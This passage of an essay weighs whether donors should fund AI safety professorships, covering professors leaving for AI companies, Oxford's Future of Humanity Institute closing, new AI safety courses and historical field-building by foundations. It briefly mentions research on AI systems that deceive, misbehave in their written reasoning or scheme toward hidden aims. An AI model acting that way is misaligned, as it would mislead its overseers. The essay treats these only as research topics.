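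| David Krueger | Montréal, formerly Cambridge | None | He moved to another university |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | None | He has two research groups there |

The list leaves out anyone who resigned from a university altogether, since they would no longer have a university group. Someone can also keep the same title while their daily work changes a lot.

Bowman is the clearest example. He had tenure at New York University (NYU) when he began a research leave in summer 2022, and he has since spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. On an older university page, he wrote that he was still advising research at NYU but "not accepting new students". On his personal page, he now describes the leave as long-term. For a donor, this could be worse than a resignation, because a department usually can't appoint a permanent replacement while the professor still holds the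 post.

NYU's safety work has continued in Bowman's absence. The NYU Alignment Research Group studies language models with attention to the longer-term effects of very capable AI. Bowman says he led it from 2022 to 2024, but NYU (2026) still named him in July as one of its three leaders, alongside the assistant professors He He and Mengye Ren. NYU was announcing a $25,000 gift from Microsoft, enough to support one PhD student for about three months. Because the group had two other professors, it could keep admitting students, whereas a department with only one safety professor would have had to stop.

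Bowman and He also supervised a postdoc together, Shi Feng, who finished in 2024, two years into Bowman's leave, and became an assistant professor at George Washington University. According to He's page *PhD students*, the three former PhD students went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and the three former postdocs all became assistant professors. Six people are far too few to establish a pattern, and not all of them work on safety. Still, postdocs have already turned down company pay once, so funding them might suit a donor who mainly wants more teachers.

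Dragan and Steinhardt, both professors at Berkeley, have each taken on a second demanding job. FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor, and CHAI still includes her among its faculty. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems. He also runs a research group at the university, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Working for a nonprofit may be better for the field than working for a company, but running one can take just as much time away from students.

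None of the 37 graduates on BAIR's list named Dragan or Steinhardt as an adviser. That could mean their labs have shrunk, or just that none of their students happened to finish that year.

Toronto has one professor who divides his time between the university and a company, and another who left and came back. According to his University of Toronto page, Grosse is an associate professor there and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he studies how training data shapes a model's behaviour. A PhD student he supervised with Geoffrey Hinton has joined the same team, according to the student's own university page. The graduate's move is the second kind of leak, but they still work on safety, and Grosse still has a lab in Toronto.

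Duvenaud led a team of five at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV. He then returned to the University of Toronto, where he co-directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute and works on a different research topic than before. MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes his main subject now as keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests after AGI arrives.

Krueger left Cambridge for another university. He is now an assistant professor in Montréal and has held a government-funded AI chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. He still trains students for the field, but no longer at Cambridge. If a donor had endowed a chair for him at Cambridge, the chair would have stayed there when he left. A donor who funded his research year by year could have kept funding it in Canada.

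Conitzer has stayed at Carnegie Mellon, perhaps partly because of the kind of work he does. In the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he presents a 2026 paper which proves that an AI assistant can't all at once give well-meaning people the most help possible, avoid giving malicious people the most help possible, and give the same advice regardless of who is asking. A proof like this doesn't need a large computing cluster, so a company has less to offer someone who works this way. A donor worried about departures could favour such subjects, but that would neglect problems that researchers can study only on large models.

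Courses probably suffer sooner than research when a professor takes a company job. A professor on leave usually doesn't teach, so the department has to find a substitute or drop the course. But the professor can still talk to a few PhD students every week, as Bowman did.

### When the university closes the institute

A group can also lose its university home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first university groups to study the risks of advanced AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered the institute up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

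Many of its researchers stayed in the field. Its AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom resigned from Oxford and set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Owain Evans runs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and Anders Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Toby Ord stayed at Oxford but moved to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Still, Oxford lost a place where philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists worked on these questions together and younger people could get started.

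More money would not have saved the institute, because the faculty decided whether it could raise any. Most of the staff were on fixed-term contracts, so the faculty could close the institute by letting their contracts expire. Permanent professors would have been much harder to remove. This is one of the better arguments for funding permanent posts rather than research institutes, although a permanent post doesn't stop its holder from leaving.

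### Professors who return, and staff who might

Some company jobs help a professor's students. Unlike most academics, Duvenaud has worked at a company that builds some of the most advanced AI systems. His team at Anthropic designed tests to support the company's published safety commitments, and in October 2025 he gave a public lecture in Toronto on testing models for dangerous capabilities (University of Toronto, *Distinguished Lecture Series*, 2025). Nobody has measured whether supervisors with this experience train better safety researchers, but they seem likely to choose more useful problems.

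Professors can also hold both jobs from the start. An NYU research group lists its alumnus Pavel Izmailov as both an assistant professor at NYU and a scientist at Anthropic. This may be the only way for some universities to hire people whom companies also want. But a donor could pay for a full-time supervisor and get a part-time one, so the agreement should state how much time the professor will spend at the university and how many students they will supervise.

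Such arrangements may be getting harder to negotiate. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab would let established academics keep at least a part-time university post and continue training graduate students. Some people still turn the companies down. One NYU academic told Fortune he had received "many" offers but put his university commitments first.

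People who leave a university can still teach. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists him as a mentor in its training programme, so he still helps newcomers while working at Anthropic. A count of new professors would not include this kind of training.

The flow from universities to companies could also reverse. In 2017, Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, warned that universities "could never match the salaries being paid in the private sector" (quoted in Gofman and Jin). On 8 October 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many safety-minded staff follow that advice, universities could have a much better choice of candidates for safety professorships.

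If Bengio is right that people who care about safety should leave frontier companies, a donor shouldn't give full credit for graduates who join them. For example, if a lab has added ten safety researchers by year 20 and five of them work at these companies, counting each of those five as half reduces the total to 7.5, before any loss to compounding.

It is too early to know how many people will follow his advice, and those who do may prefer a nonprofit, which can hire them in weeks. A university search is much slower, and the committee judges candidates largely on their publications, which could be a serious obstacle for someone who has spent years on unpublished work. A donor could help by paying for a visiting post of a year or two, during which a former company researcher could publish openly, teach a course and begin supervising students before the department votes on a permanent job.

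## How courses and departmental norms reach students outside the lab

A safety professor also affects students who never join the lab. A course can reach tens or hundreds of students a year, compared with one or two new PhD students. The professor can also influence the department's decisions so that AI safety becomes an ordinary choice of subject for other professors' students. But a university may be able to get both effects without a new post.

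### The courses of 2025 and 2026

Roger Grosse taught a course on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Toronto in early 2024. He wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that, to his knowledge, it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four courses had started in the previous six months. At least nine universities taught some version of the subject in 2025 and 2026.

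The best-documented course is Harvard's. Boaz Barak, a professor there who also works part time at OpenAI, taught the university's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. According to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), it was a graduate course whose weekly topics included jailbreaks, interpretability, deception by AI systems, economic effects and military uses. Barak calls the course a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*.

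Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and 69 took the course. The official evaluation, Harvard (2025), puts enrolment at 65. Students reproduced a result from a published safety paper, then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages, usually in groups of two to four.

Max Lamparth created CS120, an introduction to AI safety at Stanford, while he was a postdoc advised by three professors, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. The timetables from Stanford (2024) and Stanford (2025) list him as the lecturer for most classes in both autumns, on topics such as reward functions, adversarial attacks and how people could supervise very capable AI. Students take weekly quizzes and can write a literature review or policy recommendations instead of running an experiment. Lamparth is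 now a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy institute, according to his newer Stanford profile. Stanford therefore got a regular course without hiring a professor to teach it, but the course depended on Lamparth in both years.

Stanford professors also take turns running a safety seminar, CS521, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026). A course run this way should continue if any one teacher leaves.

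A safety expert on the permanent staff doesn't guarantee a yearly course, as the example of Toronto shows. The University of Toronto's *Past Courses*, which lists Grosse's teaching up to winter 2025, includes alignment only once. In autumn 2026 another professor, Yevgeny Liokumovich, taught the course described in the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), with room for 60 students. It has a mathematics course code, and Liokumovich recommends lecture notes by Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell. This is the closest any of these courses comes to continuing under a new teacher, although it is in another department.

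Professors teach most of the other courses for credit. Scott Niekum taught UMass Amherst's alignment course, *CS 690S* (2026), in spring 2026, and UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists it again for the autumn. Peter Henderson taught the Princeton seminar *COS 598A* (2025), and Yu-Xiang Wang taught UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025). Three instructors share the University of Tübingen's lecture course *AI Safety* (2026).

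AI safety courses vary a lot between universities. At Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Bajcsy, a former CHAI student, teaches a graduate seminar on robot safety, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), which also ran in spring 2025. MIT's *Spring 2026 Subjects* (2026) lists an undergraduate alignment course that draws on political theory and computer science. Its teachers, Bailey Flanigan and Bernardo Zacka, are both in the political science department, and Flanigan is also in computer science. A donor worried about humans losing control of AI might consider only part of either course relevant.

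Teaching that is less formal needs fewer staff. Fazl Barez lectured on a five-day course at Oxford in October 2025, with guests including Yoshua Bengio (Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, 2025). At Berkeley, Will Fithian is the contact for a graduate reading group (UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability*, 2026). Student groups also run introductory courses. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lasts eight weeks, meets weekly in small sections, and assigns no work outside those meetings. AI Safety UCI (2026), a group at UC Irvine, offers a similar course with dinner.

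A course for credit usually needs a professor, but a donor doesn't have to create the professorship; Barak, for example, was already at Harvard. A commenter on Rinberg's essay, who identified themselves as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, invited faculty and graduate students elsewhere to run the same seminar and said the funder might help with administrative costs.

The direct costs are small. Barak reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the first project and $500 for the second. If all 69 students had worked in groups of two to four and spent the full allowance, the total would have been roughly $9,500 to $19,000, but most spent much less. Staff time is harder to find. The Harvard course had four teaching assistants, and Rinberg says it took a lot of his time. Even so, students rated the feedback on their work 3.59 out of 5, slightly below the department's average, though they rated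 the course overall well above average.

### From enrolment to researchers

The number of researchers a course adds each year is its annual enrollment multiplied by the share of students who move into safety research because of it. With 80 students and a 2% share, the course adds 1.6 researchers a year, about the same as the 1.5 PhD students who join the lab each year in the cohort model.

Suppose the professor teaches the course every year from year 3 to year 20, which makes 18 classes and 1,440 students.

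| Share who move into safety because of the course | People added each year | People added by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 28.8 |
| 5% | 4 | 72 |

In the earlier example, the lab added about six people by year 20, not counting those who would have entered the field anyway. The course would add as many if *c* were 0.4%, or one student in 240, and almost five times as many if *c* were 2%.

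These people would have much less training than PhD students, however. Students in the Harvard course spent 2.75 hours a week in class and reported an average of about 5.5 hours a week on other coursework, or about 107 hours over 13 weeks. A six-year PhD takes more than 11,000 hours, at 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year. A course may persuade someone to work on safety, but they will usually need to learn how to do it elsewhere. If they learn in the same professor's lab, a donor should count them only once.

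The evidence for a *c* of 2%, or about one student in a class of 65, is weak. In Harvard's evaluation, one student reported a stronger desire to work in safety research and another had discovered a new research direction. A third praised the course but said it hadn't "inspired me to entirely shift my research interests". Of the 30 students who answered a question about dissertations, 23 rated the course excellent at pointing to a possible topic or lab. These responses are encouraging, but they were collected at the end of term, too early to know what anyone would do.

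Many of Harvard's students were also already interested in AI safety. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) says that anyone from Harvard or MIT who wanted a seat first had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Three students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, blogged about the course and explained why they enrolled. Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group, so if Chooi becomes a safety researcher, the course will deserve at most part of the credit.

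Selection makes a course look more effective than it is. A large introductory course would reach more people who had never considered safety, though a smaller share of them would probably want to work on it. It would also need a different design. Rinberg doubts that Harvard's course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades.

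The earlier estimate for BlueDot's courses implies a *c* of about 1.4%, but it depends on an assumed effect, so it can't confirm a rate close to 2%.

Following one class for several years wouldn't help much in estimating *c*. If *c* is 2%, there is a 20% chance that nobody in a class of 80 moves into safety because of the course. And if a donor tracked all 80 and found that nobody had, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7%.

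A better test would be to hold a lottery among applicants who pass the homework, then compare the careers of those admitted with the careers of those turned away. Even this would need many classes to detect an effect. Suppose ten universities each admitted 80 students and turned away another 80, and 7% of the first group and 5% of the second later worked on safety. The difference would be 16 people, but chance alone could produce a difference of 18. Until someone runs a much larger study, a donor should treat 2% as a guess and check whether the gift would still be worthwhile at 0.2%.

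### How a department's norms change

A safety professor has more influence on hiring before the department votes, by suggesting that a job advertisement mention safety or explaining to the search committee why a candidate's papers matter. In a department of fifty, one professor's vote rarely decides the outcome. The professor can also explain to colleagues why a doctoral applicant's work matters. A student in another lab who wants to write a thesis on safety has a better chance of doing so if someone on the thesis committee can judge the work.

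Academic attitudes toward AI safety have changed a lot. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia "is not hurting for students". Any professor hired during those years would have seen their department become friendlier to safety, whatever the professor did.

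Students and funders may have done more to change professors' minds than colleagues did. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how demand for advisers drew language-processing researchers into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They wrote, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This suggests that donors can change what existing professors work on by funding students, as well as by funding a new colleague.

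It also suggests that a department can adopt a subject's popular research topics along with the subject itself. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its interpretability work. A safety professor with good judgement could help by telling students when a popular topic is unpromising.

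A donor could measure a department's norms by counting the job advertisements that name safety, the safety researchers it hires after the first, and the safety theses by students whose main adviser is someone else. The last count matters because theses from the funded professor's own lab say little about the rest of the department. For any of these counts, the donor would need to compare the department with similar ones that had no safety professor:

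effect of the post = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the department's yearly counts before and after the hire, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the averages for the comparison departments. If safety theses outside the lab rose from one a year to five, but from one to four in the comparison departments, the hire would account for one extra thesis a year rather than four.

The evidence so far is suggestive but doesn't amount to such a test. UC Irvine and Binghamton include safety topics in their job advertisements, but a single advertisement doesn't show whether a department has changed. At UMass Amherst, several people teach the subject. Niekum has a course, and Eugene Bagdasarian, Brian Levine and Amir Houmansadr ran a seminar on safety, privacy and security, *Computer Science 692PA* (2025). One safety researcher may have made it easier to hire others, or existing security researchers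 may have become interested in AI.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety has more than 16 affiliated professors, including Dorsa Sadigh, a former CHAI student. They come from seven departments, and many work on subjects such as aircraft, robots and fairness. Madeleine Udell, one of them, teaches *MS&E 318* (2026), a broader optimisation course that includes alignment strategies for language models. The centre's size is good evidence that "AI safety" is now a respectable label at Stanford, but weaker evidence that more people there study loss of control.

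General courses may show how safety reaches other students better than dedicated safety courses do, because their students haven't chosen the subject. One machine-learning course scheduled a single lecture on safety, between fairness and model compression (CMU, 2026). A language-model course at the University of Chicago assigns papers on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. One lecture or a few papers will rarely change a career, but students who have seen safety taught as a normal topic may be less reluctant to propose a thesis on it.

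A professor can also spread norms that a donor dislikes. One Harvard student complained that Barak's course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the speakers, though other students found the speakers the best part of the course. Eight of the guest lecturers on the schedule worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and two worked at independent safety organisations. Barak told students about his own job at OpenAI and wrote that he would be glad to see them work for governments, nonprofits or OpenAI's competitors.

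### Training and publishing outside universities

Departmental norms matter less if people can become safety researchers without a department. Transformer describes a "parallel universe" the field has built, in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants don't need a professor's approval to work on safety, though many of them may also be at universities.

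Speed is one reason for the separate system. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore post papers online before review, or write for LessWrong, a discussion forum. Krueger found that safety researchers outside academia had other reasons for avoiding conferences. Some already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, some didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and others were too busy or unwilling.

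A hiring committee that looks for conference papers could overlook someone whose best work is on a forum. Conversely, a professional job in alignment isn't enough for membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Its moderators require newcomers to earn the trust of existing members. Personal contacts also matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. A department's good opinion won't help a student much with an employer who hires that way, though an adviser who knows the employer might.

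A professor who changes a department's norms mainly affects people who want a PhD or an academic career. Others can study AI safety and publish their work without going through the department, as they already do. AI Safety UCI will consider people for membership if they have completed BlueDot's course instead of the group's own programme, and Harvard's students published 11 LessWrong posts about their work.

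Universities could still influence the outside system by checking its results. A paper cited by Transformer warns that research on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, risks repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach language to apes fifty years ago, with a close-knit group already convinced of the danger reading too much into ambiguous behaviour. Rinberg came to a similar view of academia's role after teaching the Harvard course. He writes that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics could find out when those results stop holding. His students did some of this in their midterm assignment, reproducing a published result and then changing the model, data or prompts to see if it still held.

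## What earlier donors achieved by building academic fields

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI in 2016 partly because it had the impression that donors who succeeded in building new fields had very often created academic centres. CHAI is only ten years old, so older fields are the best evidence of what such gifts lead to over several decades, including after the donor stops paying.

Open Philanthropy was still investigating the history at the time. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) reported the results a year later. Its main conclusion is that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, often work. Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories but examined only one field, bioethics, fairly thoroughly, and warns that the impressions of the others are more likely to be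 mistaken.

A bigger worry is that the choice of cases is skewed towards successes. Muehlhauser started from lists of philanthropy's achievements, including a casebook that Open Philanthropy describes as covering "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. He then favoured cases that resembled AI safety in 2016 and had good written histories, and people rarely write good histories of fields that never got going.

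A collection like this can show how many successful fields had centres, but a donor also needs to know how many failed ones did. Let *p* be the share of all field-building attempts that succeed, *a* the share of successes that had a centre, and *b* the share of failures that had one. An attempt with a centre then succeeds with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a fifth of attempts to build a field succeed, and 90% of the successes had a centre. If 90% of the failures also had a centre, the chance of success with a centre is still 20%. If only 30% of the failures had a centre, the chance is 43%. Nobody has counted the failures, so even if Open Philanthropy's impression is correct, a donor can't tell from it whether to found a centre.

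*Philanthropy's Success Stories*, an Open Philanthropy essay about the same casebook, finds few cases where a foundation's strategy within its sector seemed crucial, and offers the guess that the choice of sector mattered most. If that is right, the decision to fund AI safety matters more than the choice between a chair and a centre.

### Bioethics

In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised ethical questions that most American doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began studying them, and donors paid for institutions where they could work on them full time. The Rockefeller Foundation was an early funder of the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

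Muehlhauser estimates that donors and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics by the end of the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Many instructors used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by early members of the Kennedy Institute, because there had been no market for such books and so nobody had published a rival.

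Bioethics is the most encouraging case for a donor, since building the field was cheap and fairly quick. But the historian Robert Baker argues that bioethicists succeeded because the American Medical Association had given up its authority over medical ethics. In Europe, where medical societies kept that authority, bioethicists had much less influence. In Muehlhauser's summary, the donors did the obvious things and got lucky.

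AI companies employ safety researchers and publish their own safety policies, so they have not left a similar gap. There is more room in teaching, because universities have only recently begun to offer AI safety courses. A professor who writes the textbook most of these courses use could have a large influence before any of their PhD students graduate.

### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

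Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. For example, a scholar might ask whether a fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is large enough to deter a crime. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, with some help from a foundation, the Volker Fund. Its largest donor arrived a few decades later. Muehlhauser relies mainly on Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) for what happened next.

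Much of the early growth came from one law professor, Henry Manne, who was unusually good at raising money. He taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks, and in 1974 founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, which moved to Emory University in 1980 and later to George Mason University. He also ran the Olin Fellows, a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of its 33 fellows, 16 (48%) got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. The figure for CHAI's former PhD students is 22%, but Manne could choose people who already wanted to combine law and economics.

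The John M. Olin Foundation, created by a businessman who thought courts and legislatures were damaging prosperity, learned about law and economics from Manne. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* describes how the foundation began with scholarships and later became more methodical. In the early 1980s it started funding programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes or centres opened at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto.

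According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, the Olin Foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics from 1977 to 2002, on scholars, conferences, books, graduate students and centres. That is about $2.7 million a year, not much more than Open Philanthropy was giving CHAI alone by 2021, though a dollar was worth more in Olin's time. Teles traced only $4.45 million from Olin and other conservative foundations for 1985 to 1989, the years when the programmes spread fastest. That figure is a minimum. In 2017 prices it is a little over $9 million, less than Georgetown received for its Bertrand Chair.

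Olin could achieve so much with so little money partly because the law schools already had professors. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* describes a programme, begun in 1987, that supports faculty and student research, holds seminars and awards student fellowships. More than 200 scholars from around the country have spoken at its main seminar. The programme is much closer to a centre grant than to an endowed chair.

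By the 1980s law and economics was entering the mainstream of legal scholarship, and Teles calls it the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years. George Mason became the first law school to build its curriculum around the subject. Henry Farrell writes on the blog Crooked Timber (2009) that Manne made George Mason explicitly libertarian, while Olin spread programmes across many schools, including ones that weren't conservative.

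Good problems were also easy to find. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared early research to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat", and joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. AI safety has many unsolved problems, but few are so easy to solve.

The donors got less of what they wanted than the field's growth suggests. U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) quotes Teles as writing that many of the field's most prestigious practitioners "are quite liberal", although its crucial early funding came from conservative foundations. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, also cites Teles as saying that as the subject became mainstream, moderate liberals increasingly dominated it and the work became more mathematical, which made it less useful to non-economists. AI safety could drift in the same way as departments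 hire more safety professors.

### A course that changed judges' decisions

Manne also ran an economics course for federal judges, which has produced some of the best evidence that teaching can change what people do at work. About twenty judges at a time spent two weeks at a beachside hotel, expenses paid, listening to economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) measured how the judges' decisions changed afterwards.

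A simple comparison would be misleading, because judges who sign up for an economics course may differ from those who don't. But Manne admitted judges first come, first served, and until the late 1980s the course often had more applicants than places, so some had to wait for the next year's class. Ash and colleagues could therefore compare judges who had just attended with judges who would attend later. They estimated

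*Y* = judge effect + court-and-year effect + *γ* × *Z* + controls + error

Here *Y* is a judge's decision in a case, and *Z* is 1 if the judge has already taken the course and 0 otherwise. The judge and court-and-year effects serve the same purpose as the university and year effects in Gofman and Jin's study of departing professors, so *γ* is the average change in a judge's decisions after the course. Courts assign most cases roughly at random, so judges had little chance to choose cases that suited their new ideas.

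After the course, judges were about 15 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. The estimate falls to about 10 points when the comparison includes judges who never attended. In criminal cases, judges became roughly 4 to 6 points more likely to impose a prison sentence, although this result is not statistically significant when the analysis includes all the controls.

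The judges also used more economic language in their opinions for a few years. Over their whole careers the difference was small and not significant, which Ash and colleagues attribute to economic ideas spreading to everyone else. The effect on sentencing may have lasted longer. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, those who had taken the course gave sentences about ten months longer than their colleagues did.

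The evidence has some weaknesses. Voting against agencies dipped three years before judges took the course, which shouldn't happen if the timing of attendance was unrelated to their views. The 2022 working paper also found more conservative votes in economic cases, but could not rule out that the judges were already moving in that direction. The abstract of the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026) includes neither that finding nor a fragile one about antitrust.

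Ash and colleagues can't tell whether the course worked by giving judges better tools or by persuading them of its funders' politics. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for it, and conservative lecturers taught the more contentious topics. Either way, the study is better evidence for short courses aimed at powerful people than for professorships. A federal judge had life tenure and could apply the lessons the following week, whereas a student on an AI safety course may never make an important decision about AI. A safety professor could teach a summer course for regulators or company managers, but a visiting lecturer could do that too.

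The study also suggests a way to evaluate safety courses without a lottery. A popular course could admit qualified applicants in order of application and guarantee the rest a place the following year. Researchers could then compare the two groups before the second group takes the course.

### The Whitaker Foundation and biomedical engineering

Biomedical engineering applies engineering to medicine, for example to build heart pumps and imaging machines. Its main American donor, Uncas Whitaker, was an engineer who made a fortune from electrical connectors. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006), Whitaker endowed a professorship in technology and health science at MIT in 1967. But one chair was evidently not enough to establish the discipline. William Brody, the president of Johns Hopkins, recalled that in the 1970s most universities still didn't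 think biomedical engineering was "a bona fide field".

Whitaker died in 1975, and he and his wife Helen left $131 million to the Whitaker Foundation. For roughly its first fifteen years, the foundation gave away about 5% of its assets a year. In 1991 its governing committee decided to spend everything and close in 2006. Whitaker had suggested that the foundation close within 40 years, and the committee had seen other foundations drift from their donors' aims. It also thought only massive spending could establish the field, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation were turning down proposals that combined engineering and medicine.

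*A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports that a stock market boom in the 1990s helped raise the Whitaker Foundation's annual spending to $70 million. By the time it closed, the foundation had awarded $825 million. It supported the development of 30 departments, paid for buildings, textbooks and internships, and gave $275 million in grants to young researchers in its last fifteen years. It usually required universities to match or nearly match its money, to give them a reason to continue. Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering* reports that the university's last task under its Whitaker award was to open new core facilities.

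The grants let young researchers produce enough results to apply for funding elsewhere. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last grants, told Bloom that NIH would almost certainly have rejected the work at that stage, but that the results should now be convincing enough to win its support. An AI safety donor could do the same by paying for a new professor's first few projects, without having to endow the post.

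The number of biomedical engineering departments grew quickly. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed Into Existence* gives 22 departments in the early 1990s and 80 later. A history from the Biomedical Engineering Society (BMES) counts degree programmes instead, which rose from about 50 in 1990 to over 100 by 2003. Departments nearly quadrupled while programmes roughly doubled, so many universities must already have been teaching the subject through loose groups of professors, and some of the new departments made those groups permanent.

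The new departments were still valuable, because a department controls its own hiring and admissions, while a centre usually has to persuade other departments to hire its people. Don Giddens, the dean of engineering at Georgia Tech, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that new departments would give the field "real permanence". AI safety is unlikely to get its own departments soon, so its professors will depend on colleagues in computer science for hiring and admissions.

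The number of students receiving biomedical engineering degrees also grew, more than tripling since 2002 according to ASEE Prism's *Growth Factor*. Linsenmeier and Saterbak (2020), in *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education*, count 118 accredited undergraduate programmes in the United States, fourteen years after the foundation closed. They think the number is levelling off, but there is no sign of a collapse.

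Philanthropy Roundtable credits the foundation with launching the careers of 1,500 biomedical engineers. Its $825 million works out to $550,000 per career, about the cost of a six-year PhD at the $100,000 a year assumed earlier. But that figure attributes all the spending on buildings and departments to those careers, and it leaves out the universities' matching money.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Shu Chien, a bioengineering professor at UC San Diego, thought the field would have taken another 20 years to reach the same point without the Whitaker Foundation. He was well placed to judge, but people tend to speak kindly of a donor that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their field. The slides *BME education after Whitaker* list the foundation as one of four reasons for the growth, alongside new technology, a better understanding of biology and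 student interest. The federal government also created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in 2000. In 2006 that institute planned to make $270 million in grants, nearly four times Whitaker's annual spending.

### Attempts that failed or faded

Law and economics seems to have lost energy when its main donor, the Olin Foundation, deliberately spent all its money and closed in late 2005. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that the movement had lost both its momentum and its funding. The economist Robert Litan told the magazine that the work had become very mathematical and hard to understand. Law schools did not drop the subject, however, and Stanford still runs its Olin programme. When a donor leaves, the professors and courses may remain, but fewer people may try anything new.

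Other conservative legal projects failed while donors were still funding them. Before 1980, donors spent millions of dollars on law firms meant to bring conservative public-interest cases. The firms slowed some liberal causes, but Teles found that none came close to matching two later organisations' record of important Supreme Court cases. The donors had organised the firms by region, which tied them to local businesses, and those businesses dropped their free-market principles when they could profit from government intervention. Michael Horowitz set out these failings in a 1980 report, and over the next decade or so the donors moved their money to new organisations.

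AI safety has a similar problem with companies. A university group that depends on an AI company for money, computing power or access to models may find it awkward to publish results that damage the company. This is a good reason for independent donors to fund professors, even if companies offer to pay.

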